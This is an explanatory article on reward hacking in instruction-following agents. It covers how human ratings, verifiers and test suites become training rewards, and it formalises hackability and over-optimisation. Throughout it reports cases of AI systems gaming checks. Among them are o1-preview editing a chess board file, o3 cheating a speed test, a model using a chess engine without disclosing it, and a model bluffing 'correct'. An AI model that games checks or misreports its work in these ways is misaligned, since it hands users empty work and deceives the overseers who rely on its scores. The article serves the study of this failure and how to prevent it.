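# Reward hacking in instruction-following agents: when outputs pass the check but miss the intent

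## Passing the check without following the instruction

Instruction-following agents are language models trained to do what people ask in ordinary words, from writing a title to fixing a bug. To train them, developers need a way to score whether an output follows the instruction. The compliance signal is the source of that score, which can be a human rating, a program, a checklist graded by another language model, or a suite of software tests. Reward hacking happens when a model learns to earn a high score without giving the person what they asked for.

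*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a user asks for a blog post title wrapped in double angle brackets and shows the format as `<<title>>`. A short program checks the answer by searching for a matching pair of brackets. A model can therefore get full marks by returning `<<title>>` unchanged, without writing a title for the post.

That example is an illustration, but the same researchers also collected outputs from a real training run without the safeguard their paper proposes. One prompt asked whether a restaurant review was positive or negative, and also asked for italics in at least two places, capital letters throughout and fewer than three uses of the letter "y". The model answered "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY". Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) give a starker example in *LIFT*. Their prompt requested a chapter of an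 alternate history of China's 1911–1912 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered only "China" and earned the maximum reward.

Each of these prompts has two parts, which *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls the request and the constraints. The request is the task, and the constraints are conditions the answer must also meet, such as a length or a format. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an output meets a stated requirement. It can easily end up checking only the constraints, and then an answer that meets them but has no substance scores as well as a good one.

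### Four links between a wish and a number

A person expresses what they want in an instruction, a grader judges the output, and that judgment is turned into the number used in training. Some of what the person wants can be lost at each step.

The intent is what the person wants, including whatever they would obviously expect but did not write. Someone who asks for a blog title expects it to be about their post. They also expect it not to be the word "title", though almost nobody would write that down. An instruction also fails to convey the person's meaning when its wording supports two readings.

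The next loss occurs when a grader checks less than the instruction asks for. In the bracket example, the instruction asked for a title but the program tested only for the brackets, so a clearer instruction would have changed nothing. Human graders lose information because they have limited time and a limited view. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared video clips of one to two seconds, typically took three to five seconds to answer, and were told to judge only what they saw in the clip. A false approval occurs when a grader accepts an output that does not meet the intent.

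Last, the judgment has to become a number. A careful reader might think an answer well organised, wrong about one date and a little curt, but training receives a single score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this as compression in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Very different behaviours end up with the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive equal reward. The run that produced "China" used only two scores, 1.0 for an answer that met every constraint and 1/256 for one that missed any, so a fine chapter that used the word "the" a dozen times would have received 1/256.

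The model receives only a score, so every compliance signal is a measurable proxy for what people actually want. Tracing the chain from intent to score is useful mainly for finding where a given proxy went wrong. If the wording failed to capture the intent, someone should rewrite the instruction, but that wastes effort when the problem is in the grader.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that does not achieve what the proxy was meant to measure. A useless answer that scores badly is not reward hacking, and training already discourages it.

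Recent definitions share this core but differ in their details. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, describes the behavior as a model improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts. It warns against pooling the different mechanisms into one rate, since gaming a learned score and gaming a visible test are separate problems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases by where the flaw is. Some require changing the reward because it credits the wrong thing. Others have a reasonable reward but require fixing a bug or an unstated rule in the environment. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and environment together specify the task.

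For a prompt x and an output y, Wang and colleagues write r\*(x, y) for the output's true value to the person and r̃(x, y) for its proxy score. They define reward hacking as occurring when training shifts probability towards outputs with high r̃ while r\* gets worse. This is narrower than the everyday sense because it describes a change over training, not a single bad output. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* goes further and defines hackability as a formal property of a pair of reward functions. Under any of these definitions, detecting the problem requires a second measurement that is closer to r\* than r̃ is.

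A second measurement helps separate hacking from inability, where the agent tried and failed. Yoon and colleagues gave models the same requests with and without an added constraint, and had three LLM judges (language models that grade another model's output) rate how well each response answered the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro could clearly answer one of the questions, since it gave a full explanation that scored 9.33 out of 10 when it received the request alone. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers in the answer, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which satisfied the verifier but scored 2.00 with the judges.

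This comparison is inconclusive, because doing two things at once is harder than doing either alone. The "China" prompt is an extreme case, because hardly anyone could write a chapter in which no word appears more than a handful of times. Comparing the same model before and after training gives better evidence. Yoon and colleagues trained models in five configurations on the verifier's reward alone, then looked at prompts whose constraints the model met both before and after training. On those prompts, a single LLM judge scored the answers an average of 1.26 points lower after training, on the ten-point scale. Difficulty is a poor explanation for the decline, since the models had already met these constraints with better answers.

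An honest misreading is also different from a hack. Suppose a user wants a title for a post about mercury, meaning the metal, and the model writes a good title about the planet. A clearer instruction would fix this. A hack is shaped by the check, so clarifying that the user wants a title gives the model no incentive to change if the reward still depends only on brackets.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) examines whether agents playing games hack on purpose, and compares them with a child who has heard the rules of a puzzle but still sometimes makes an illegal move. It gives two kinds of evidence that the exploitation is deliberate. Some models acknowledge the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, and explicitly dismiss legitimate alternatives. Also, a model that hacks once almost always hacks again. The written reasoning is more persuasive, since a player who consistently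 misunderstood the rules would also repeat the same illegal move.

Reward hacking does not require such awareness, however. *EvalSafetyGap* points to accounts in which qualities that an evaluation omits stay neglected, even though the accounts do not assume a malicious agent. The model that wrote "China" may have had no notion of a grader, since training can produce reward hacking just by making high-scoring outputs more probable.

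### How human judgments become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on scores learned from human judgments. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The standard procedure for language models has four steps.

1. Collect comparisons. A rater sees two outputs and says which is better. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, on simulated robots and Atari games, raters could also declare a tie, or say that they could not compare the two, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. They chose comparisons over marks out of ten because people found it much easier to be consistent that way.

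2. Fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which output raters would prefer. It gives each output a score r, and the scores imply a probability that a rater prefers A to B: exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]. If A scores one point above B, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is about 73%. Fitting means adjusting the scores until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings work on a similar principle.

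3. Optimise the policy. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No human needs to look at most of these outputs, which is the economy of the method. In the 2017 work, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

4. Limit drift with a KL penalty. The trainer keeps a copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and charges the new policy for moving away from it. The quantity to maximise becomes the average reward minus β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy). The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each output than the reference did. An output that has become a hundred times more probable contributes about 4.6β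 to the cost.

The last step exists because the reward model has learned from a limited set of outputs and is unreliable on outputs unlike these. Christiano and colleagues had no penalty of this kind, but they kept asking for new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed. When they tested collecting all the comparisons at the start, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal. An agent maximising that reward in the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly.

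Trainers of instruction-following models now use three other signals, alone or alongside human comparisons. The first is a program that checks a constraint directly. Goldstein and colleagues describe developers reusing the checkers that score public benchmarks as training rewards. The second is a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for one prompt, which an LLM judge usually marks item by item. A rubric can cover content that no simple program could test, but it depends on the judge being right. The third is a test suite, which runs the code an agent has written and shows which tests pass, but not whether the code handles cases the tests leave out.

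### The boat and the hand

The best-known early example involves no language. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect this goal. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, its score averaged about 20% higher than that of human players.

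OpenAI concluded from this that developers often cannot capture a whole goal in a reward function, so they use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. It also suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles.

Six months later, OpenAI and DeepMind had a working method for learning from human feedback, presented in Christiano and colleagues' paper. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, describes a new kind of failure that the paper does not include. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the human evaluators to be holding it. This seems to be the first clear case of reward hacking where the reward signal came from human evaluation.

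The evaluators correctly judged what the picture showed, but from a single camera, a hand in front of an object can look much the same as a hand around it. The loss came at the third link of the chain, and OpenAI fixed it there by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. That dealt with one trick from one camera angle. The case also shows the limit of the remedy proposed for the boat, because replacing the game's score with a person moved the gap to whatever the person could not see.

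Anyone who trains an instruction-following agent has to deal with these gaps in roughly the order they arise. The trainer first writes down the intent, including the parts that seem too obvious to write. They then choose a compliance signal and decide how hard to optimise it, because past some point raising the score no longer improves the results (over-optimisation). Raters, programs, rubrics and test suites each fail in their own ways, and the trainer needs to know how before interpreting a high score. Next, the trainer audits the trained model, using evidence that played no part in its reward, and changes the training where the audit finds shortcuts. An evaluator who receives a finished model starts at the audit, but still needs to know the intent and which signal the developers used.

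## Writing down what an instruction asks for

To show that an output missed the intent, a team needs a statement of the intent that is separate from the check. If a team writes a program that counts bullet points and then describes the intent as "three bullet points", every output that passes is correct by definition. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) distinguish the ideal specification, which the designer had in mind, from the design specification, which the designer built. Unwanted behaviour can come from the gap between them. NIST, the US standards agency, also holds that an evaluation's scoring has to capture the evaluator's intent as well as resist gaming.

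People tend to leave out part of the ideal specification. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which annotators had to reproduce a complete instruction through a chat window and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

### One instruction worked through

Suppose a building manager gives an agent an inspection report and writes, "Summarise this for the tenants in exactly three bullet points, in under 60 words, and include the date of the next inspection." The inspector found the lift unsafe and closed it until 14 March. Smoke alarms are missing on the third floor, and the manager will replace them this week. The boiler passed, and the next inspection is on 2 June. A program checks the agent's answer by counting bullets and words and looking for a date.

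Written out separately from that program, the manager's intent has five parts.

| Part of the statement | What the manager wants |
|---|---|
| Request | Tell the tenants what the inspector found |
| Constraints | Three bullet points, under 60 words, the date of the next inspection |
| Expected without asking | Nothing false, no hazard left out, words that a tenant will understand |
| Shortcuts to reject | Naming the topics without the findings; giving some other date from the report; inventing a date |
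| When to ask or report | If the report has no inspection date, leave it out and tell the manager; ask before sending anything to tenants |

Here is an answer the manager could use:

- The lift is unsafe and will stay closed until 14 March.
- Smoke alarms are missing on the third floor. We will replace them this week.
- The boiler passed. The next inspection is on 2 June.

And here is one the manager could not:

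- The building has had its inspection.
- The inspector's report covers the lift, the smoke alarms and the boiler.
- The next inspection is on 2 June.

Both answers pass the program's check. Every sentence in the second answer is true, but a tenant on the third floor would not learn from it that the smoke alarms are missing. Two evaluators who had only the instruction could disagree about whether this is a bad summary or not a summary. The written statement settles the question, because the answer leaves out a hazard and uses a shortcut the manager had already ruled out. A grader who scored the request and the constraints separately would also see the problem immediately.

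The third row is the hardest to fill in because it holds what people do not think to mention. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith call these expectations "background desiderata". Their example is a programmer who wants a bug fixed and assumes that the agent will not switch to another programming language. Showing the person a few bad answers and asking what is wrong with them can help, because people often find it easier to recognise a broken expectation than to list it beforehand.

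Rejected shortcuts belong in the statement for a similar reason. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the options a person has ruled out, and why, as part of the intent that a prompt usually leaves out. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes a list for software tasks. The agent must not weaken or disable tests, write special cases for the inputs it will face, hard-code the expected outputs, or behave differently when it detects the test program. Such a list can only cover tricks that somebody has thought of, so this one starts with a general rule that only a faithful implementation of the specification counts as a solution.

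According to the same list, when the tests contradict each other or the specification, the agent should implement the specification faithfully and report the conflict. The scoring has to reward following this rule. If the inspection report had no date for the next visit, the manager's program would pass an agent that made one up and fail an agent that admitted the date was missing. Training on those scores would teach the agent to break the rule, however clearly the manager had written it.

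Whether the agent should ask depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do and how much a question would slow the work. In its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants a model facing an unclear request to give a robust answer or a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. OpenAI wants more caution when the agent is about to do something hard to undo. Askell and Carlsmith also want the agent to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they count needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. The manager's agent can reasonably draft the summary without asking whether "tenants" includes the shop on the ground floor, but it should ask before it emails two hundred households.

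Pasting the whole statement into the prompt can make the outputs worse. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, left various subsets out of the prompts, and measured which ones the outputs met anyway. Models often met the omitted requirements, but inconsistently, and were more likely to get worse at meeting them after an update. Yet putting every requirement into one prompt hurt performance, because the models struggled with long, complex instructions. The prompt therefore needs the parts that the model gets wrong without help, and the full statement is most useful to whoever builds the grader and audits the model.

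### Letter, intention and interest

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists six things an AI system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Three of these are easy to confuse when judging whether an agent did as it was told.

An agent that follows instructions in the narrowest sense does what the words say. Gabriel illustrates the danger with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. An agent that follows intentions does what the person meant by the words, which can require a lot of knowledge about language, culture and institutions. An agent that serves interests does what is objectively good for the person, whether or not they asked for it.

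Reward hacking is a failure to do what the person giving the instruction intended. The manager's agent could fail in the opposite direction by doing more than it was asked, such as ordering new smoke alarms because it judges that the tenants need them. That may well be in everybody's interest, but under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. Askell and Carlsmith want requests read "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content changed.

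Gabriel does not think an agent should always do what people intend, since people can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or harmful. Suppose the manager wanted the missing smoke alarms left out of the summary to avoid complaints. An agent that obeyed would do what the manager intended but wrong the tenants, while one that openly refused would have a good reason for going against the manager's intent. Neither would be reward hacking, and an evaluator who labels them that way will look for the problem in the grader when it is in the instruction.

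The agent's intention is harder to establish. Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody has a mathematical definition of what it means for an AI system to be trying to do something, and that asking the system is not enough because its answer may be false. For the related problem of deception, they avoid the question by looking at benefit. They call a false signal from an AI system deception if the listener's response benefits the system, for instance through a higher reward, and an error if it does not. This test is appealing because developers know what they reward. It is less decisive for a single case of reward hacking, because an honest misreading can also score well.

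### The objection from ambiguity

Definitions of reward hacking usually refer to what somebody intended. *AI Finds A Way*, for example, contrasts the specified objective with the behaviour the designers wanted. If an instruction can be read in two ways, an agent that follows the unexpected reading may not have broken any rule.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, makes this objection with a chess experiment. Dean Valentine had earlier run the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a Claude model, and Hoang repeated only the Astra half, using Valentine's prompt. According to the prompt, the model was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" against best-in-class chess algorithms, and only a win would score. The prompt listed Python and a chess library as available. It did not mention a chess engine (a program that calculates strong moves), but the model could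 reach one called Stockfish. Astra used Stockfish in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output.

Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. In five runs with this version, Astra opened the file first, never used the engine and lost every game.

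Hoang looked for a shorter fix by trying 41 wordings three times each, then gave the five most promising ten fresh runs each. None of them explicitly banned the engine. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" cut engine use to one run in ten. Three linked definitions that mentioned reasoning cut it to zero, while a definition reading only "Your own knowledge" left it at three.

The samples are small, but chance is a poor explanation for a drop from 20 out of 20 to 0 out of 5. Still, five runs are too few to reliably estimate how often Astra uses the engine under the definition. If the true rate were 45%, five games in a row without the engine would happen about once in twenty attempts. The experiment also covers only one model and one game.

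Hoang thinks Astra misunderstood. OpenAI trained the model to use tools, so it could reasonably count the tools in its environment as part of its ability, and it stopped once the definition excluded them. If Hoang is right, the original result shows that Astra failed to infer an unstated rule, not that it knowingly broke one.

The other reading is that Astra chose the interpretation that let it score until the definition ruled that interpretation out. Only a win scored, and using the engine was the way to win. Astra also had reason, from the prompt, to doubt the generous interpretation, since an evaluator learns very little about the model from a game between two engines. The lack of disclosure fits this reading slightly better, but it is weak evidence because Astra was not asked to explain how it had played. Under both readings, engine use should fall when the wording gets stricter, so the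 fall is not evidence for one over the other.

Other models show that either can happen. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) describes an earlier chess test in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model, was losing and reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". Having stated both readings of the task, it chose the first and edited the file that held the positions of the pieces.

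METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives mixed evidence on whether o3, another OpenAI model, recognizes when its exploits go against the user's intentions. When METR, which tests what AI models can do, asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans for cheating a speed test adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. On a different task, telling o3 to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat made almost no difference. But on some tasks o3 reliably answered that its exploits did match the user's intentions. METR also left one task out of its count because it was unclear whether models were breaking a rule to score better or had forgotten it.

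BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, published a small replication that contrasts with the chess result. In it, o3 cheated in all ten runs, and spelling out the rule did not help. Adding a line that threatened disqualification for cheating reduced this to three runs in ten. For Astra, by contrast, clarity was enough, although a definition may also work as a warning that somebody is paying attention.

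Anthropic notes in general terms that a model which fails to notice a problem needs different safeguards from one that notices it and carries on. Better wording is a lasting fix only when the model failed to notice. In a related objection to Hoang, Brendan Long argued that a researcher can try every phrasing and see which one works, but someone using an agent for real work needs to know in advance that it will do what they meant.

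This doesn't make reward hacking ill defined in general. No plausible reading of "write a chapter" allows a response containing only the word "China". The chess prompt is a borderline case. Writing down the intent beforehand would probably have exposed the ambiguous word, because whoever listed the shortcuts to reject would have had to decide whether using a chess engine was one of them.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, show how to test whether a model has misunderstood an instruction or is exploiting its wording. They told models to keep as many gold rings as possible while complying with the user, who then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials of this kind. When asked separately what the user wanted, it correctly chose "more than one" every time, so it had not misunderstood the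 word.

Their second test used card-game rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean either "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". Each rule appeared twice with the payoffs swapped. A model that always reads the rule the same way gains on one version and loses on the other, while a model that picks whichever reading benefits it gains on both. The researchers also included rules with only one possible outcome, to check that the models would accept a bad result when the wording left no choice. Several of the stronger models scored better than a consistent reader would, but even the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell far short of exploiting every loophole. These are older models, and their instructions gave them a goal that conflicted with the user's, so the rates are weak evidence about Astra.

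The same design can be applied to the chess prompt. An evaluator would first ask fresh copies of Astra that aren't playing a game whether "your ability" includes a chess engine. Next, the evaluator would have Astra judge whether a rival's win with an engine counts under the same prompt, and Astra would score only if the win did not count. Finally, Astra would play games in which the engine is banned but still accessible. If Astra sincerely interprets "your ability" as including tools, it should accept the rival's win even though it then gets no score, and it should obey the ban. If it uses the engine itself but disqualifies the rival for doing so, its interpretation depends on which one improves its score.

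## Why optimising a measure of compliance pulls it away from compliance

Teams usually choose a compliance signal because, before training, answers that pass the check or please the rater tend to be better than those that don't. Training a model on the signal can undo this correlation. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The adage can't be used to predict which measures will fail, or after how much training.

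### Which proxies can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022, also titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change to the model would raise its proxy score but lower its true reward. If J̃(π) is the average proxy score of a policy π and J\*(π) is its average true reward, this means there are two policies, π and π′, with J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J\*(π) > J\*(π′).

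In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares equally about all three. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, but leaves the owner worse off. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, a robot with a fixed plan cannot make this mistake, because a higher-scoring plan never cleans fewer rooms than a lower-scoring one.

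A robot that acts partly at random can raise its proxy score while cleaning fewer rooms. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic, and the robot cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. It averages 0.9 on the proxy and gives the owner 1.9 clean rooms a day. If training makes it clean only the attic, every day, the proxy rises to 1 and the owner's average falls to 1.

Language models are stochastic policies, and training can change their probabilities by any amount. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, there are only two cases in which switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. Either the two rewards rank every policy in the same order, so the proxy is as good as the goal, or one of them gives every policy the same value.

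This happens because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum: J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a), where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in situation s, and R(s, a) is the reward for that action. If the frequencies are coordinates on a map, each reward function is a steady slope across it. When two slopes point in different directions, there is always a route that goes up one and down the other. For example, on a hillside that gets higher to the north and warmer to the north-east, a walker heading west-north-west gains height and gets colder. Similarly, a policy whose frequencies can shift a little in every direction can increase one reward while reducing the other. Considering only policies that already score near the maximum doesn't prevent this, because they too have room to move in every direction.

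If the list of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, then any true reward has some proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it and cannot be hacked. This applies to a team that only picks among ten finished models, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that the team's proxy is one of these.

So almost every compliance signal is hackable, but that tells us little about any particular training run. A signal is hackable if a bad pair of policies exists anywhere, even though training may never go near either policy and the loss between them may be tiny. The definition also counts harmless pairs, where the low-scoring behaviour happens to be wonderful. For example, a score for washing dishes is hackable if some robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues wrote that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and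 noted that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking with some care.

Predicting what a run will do means following the policy as it moves. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, did this for a pass-or-fail verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up and correct answers fall from 45% to 42%. Correctness is falling whenever

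p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p),

that is, whenever accepted answers are going bad faster than new acceptances can make up for.

Their analysis also contains a feedback loop. As wrong answers make up more of what the verifier accepts, they contribute more to the next update, which favours them further. Learning the task can counteract this loop if whatever separates correct answers from rejected ones also separates them from the wrong answers that pass. The mathematics assumes perfectly smooth training and a verifier that doesn't change.

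### Proxies that were good to begin with

The definition of hackability covers absurd proxies as well as sensible ones. If a trainer rewarded the opposite of what users want, users would end up worse off, but hardly anyone would call that reward hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, which for a language model is normally the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy results in a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. In symbols, the correlation ρ between r̃ and r\* is positive under the reference policy π_ref, and J\*(π) < J\*(π_ref) for the optimised policy π.

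One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But optimising it led the self-driving cars to block the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway while the drivers behind them sat still. The correlation had held only because human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp.

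The researchers found the same in RLHF, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy scored 16.37 on the large model. Optimising the small model without a KL penalty lowered this score to 9.16, while the best penalty setting raised it to 16.81. The researchers did not train on the large model directly for comparison, because they had found that a policy could hack it too.

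Under this definition, a run that greatly improves the model and then loses most of the improvement does not count as reward hacking, because the user is still slightly better off than before. But for a trainer deciding when to stop, that run has gone badly wrong.

The definition does support a guarantee, though. Measure every gain in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

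Like KL, the χ² (chi-squared) term measures how far the policy has moved, but it grows much faster for outputs that used to be rare. An output that has become a thousand times more probable adds about 7 to the average that makes up KL and about 1,000 to the average that makes up χ². So a rising score is good evidence of compliance as long as the policy stays close to where it started, and the stronger the original correlation between score and compliance, the further the policy can safely move. In the RLHF test, a χ² penalty scored 16.94, slightly better than KL, but the difference was smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

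Distance from the base policy is harder to measure for agents that take many steps. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy on every action, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. An ordinary KL penalty on the actions failed to improve on the base policy, while a penalty on the shift in the resulting situations cut the loss by about a third. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot writing a single reply but differ for an agent that spends an hour editing files.

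### Why hard instructions invite hacking

In a hypothetical example, a prompt asks for a substantial piece of writing under a tight constraint, a milder version of the chapter in which no word could appear more than four times. The model can write a full answer, which is worth 9 out of 10 to the user and passes the verifier 40% of the time. Or it can write a nearly empty one, which is worth 2 out of 10 and passes 98% of the time because it contains so little that could break a rule. Before training, 95% of its answers are full. The model controls which kind of answer it writes, but not whether a given full answer passes.

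A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and the trainer applies a KL penalty with weight b. Putting more probability on a strategy gains its pass rate and costs b times the logarithm of how much its share has grown. At the best trade-off, pass rate minus cost has to be equal for both strategies, or shifting a little more probability would still pay. It follows that

new share ∝ starting share × exp(pass rate / b),

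with the shares then rescaled to add up to 100%. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use this rule, exponential tilting, as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

With b = 0.2, for example, the gap of 0.58 between the pass rates multiplies the odds of a near-empty answer by exp(0.58 / 0.2), or about 18. The odds started at 1 to 19, so they end up nearly even.

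| KL weight b | Near-empty share | Pass rate | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 43% | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 48% | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 49% | 68% | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 95% | 2.4 |

At b = 0.1 the pass rate has more than doubled, and anyone watching only the reward would think the run a success.

If the constraint is easier, so that full answers pass 95% of the time, and everything else stays the same, the near-empty share at b = 0.1 is only 7%. The shortcut is as bad as before and passes as often, but it has lost its advantage because full answers now pass too. Hard instructions therefore encourage hacking, because when a genuine attempt usually fails, even a very poor answer is the better choice if it reliably passes.

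Making the shortcut rare at the start gives only limited protection. Near-empty answers start at one in twenty and reach half the output when b falls to about 0.2. If they started at one in a thousand, they would reach half at about 0.08. A weak penalty also makes small differences in pass rate important. At b = 0.01, near-empty answers make up half the output even when full ones pass 95% of the time. This matters in practice because training on verifiers often uses little or no KL penalty, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes.

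The example depends heavily on the assumption that the model cannot learn to produce only the full answers that satisfy the constraint. If it could, those answers would earn as much as near-empty ones, and the near-empty share at b = 0.1 would be about 11%. Real training falls somewhere between these two cases, since a model usually gets better at the task with practice. The outcome then depends on whether the model improves before it stops producing full answers.

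Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this in training runs on small models. In one of their tasks, a model has to judge whether a short program is correct. The verdict "correct" earns a fixed reward whether or not it is true. The verdict "buggy" earns a reward only if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails. On a buggy program, the model can therefore bluff by answering "correct" for a certain reward, or make an honest attempt and risk getting nothing. The researchers divided the average reward for an honest attempt, at the success rate measured before training, by the reward for the bluff. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with this ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly every time. Runs that started below 1 generally did end that way unless the model improved quickly enough. In the worked example, the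 ratio would be 0.40 / 0.98, or about 0.41.

To isolate the effect of improvement, they compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate as the checker at the start. On a logic task with the ratio at 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs with the checker. All four lottery runs collapsed, since getting better at the task didn't increase the reward. Raising the reward for the hard option can also distort behaviour. When the ratio reached 3, the models that judged programs called about half of the correct ones buggy.

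Difficulty also matters outside training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* made three puzzle games harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. For most models and games, cheating became more common with each step. This matches the direction of the worked example but is weaker support for it, because these agents were choosing how to play without being trained on the results, and they had no fixed quality score to give up.

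How the team defines its goal determines whether the worked example counts as reward hacking under the correlation definition. If the goal is quality alone, the example does not count, because good answers tend to fail the check. Passing has an initial correlation of −0.26 with quality, so the verifier was never a proper proxy. If an answer that breaks the constraint is useless to the user, its value is its quality when it passes and zero otherwise, and the initial correlation is +0.94. Optimising the verifier at b = 0.1 still lowers the average value from 3.5 to 2.0, so the example does count. A team that finds a correlation of 0.94 between its verifier and human judgments before training therefore cannot conclude that the verifier is safe to optimise.

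### How far a team can push the score

Quality in the worked example falls from the first step. More often, training on a learned reward improves quality for a while and then reduces it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels to serve as proxies.

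They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. For both, they tracked the gold score R against the distance d from the original policy, defined as the square root of the KL divergence. The curves that fitted were

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
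- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β reflects how quickly that help wears off. Each method has its own α and β. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

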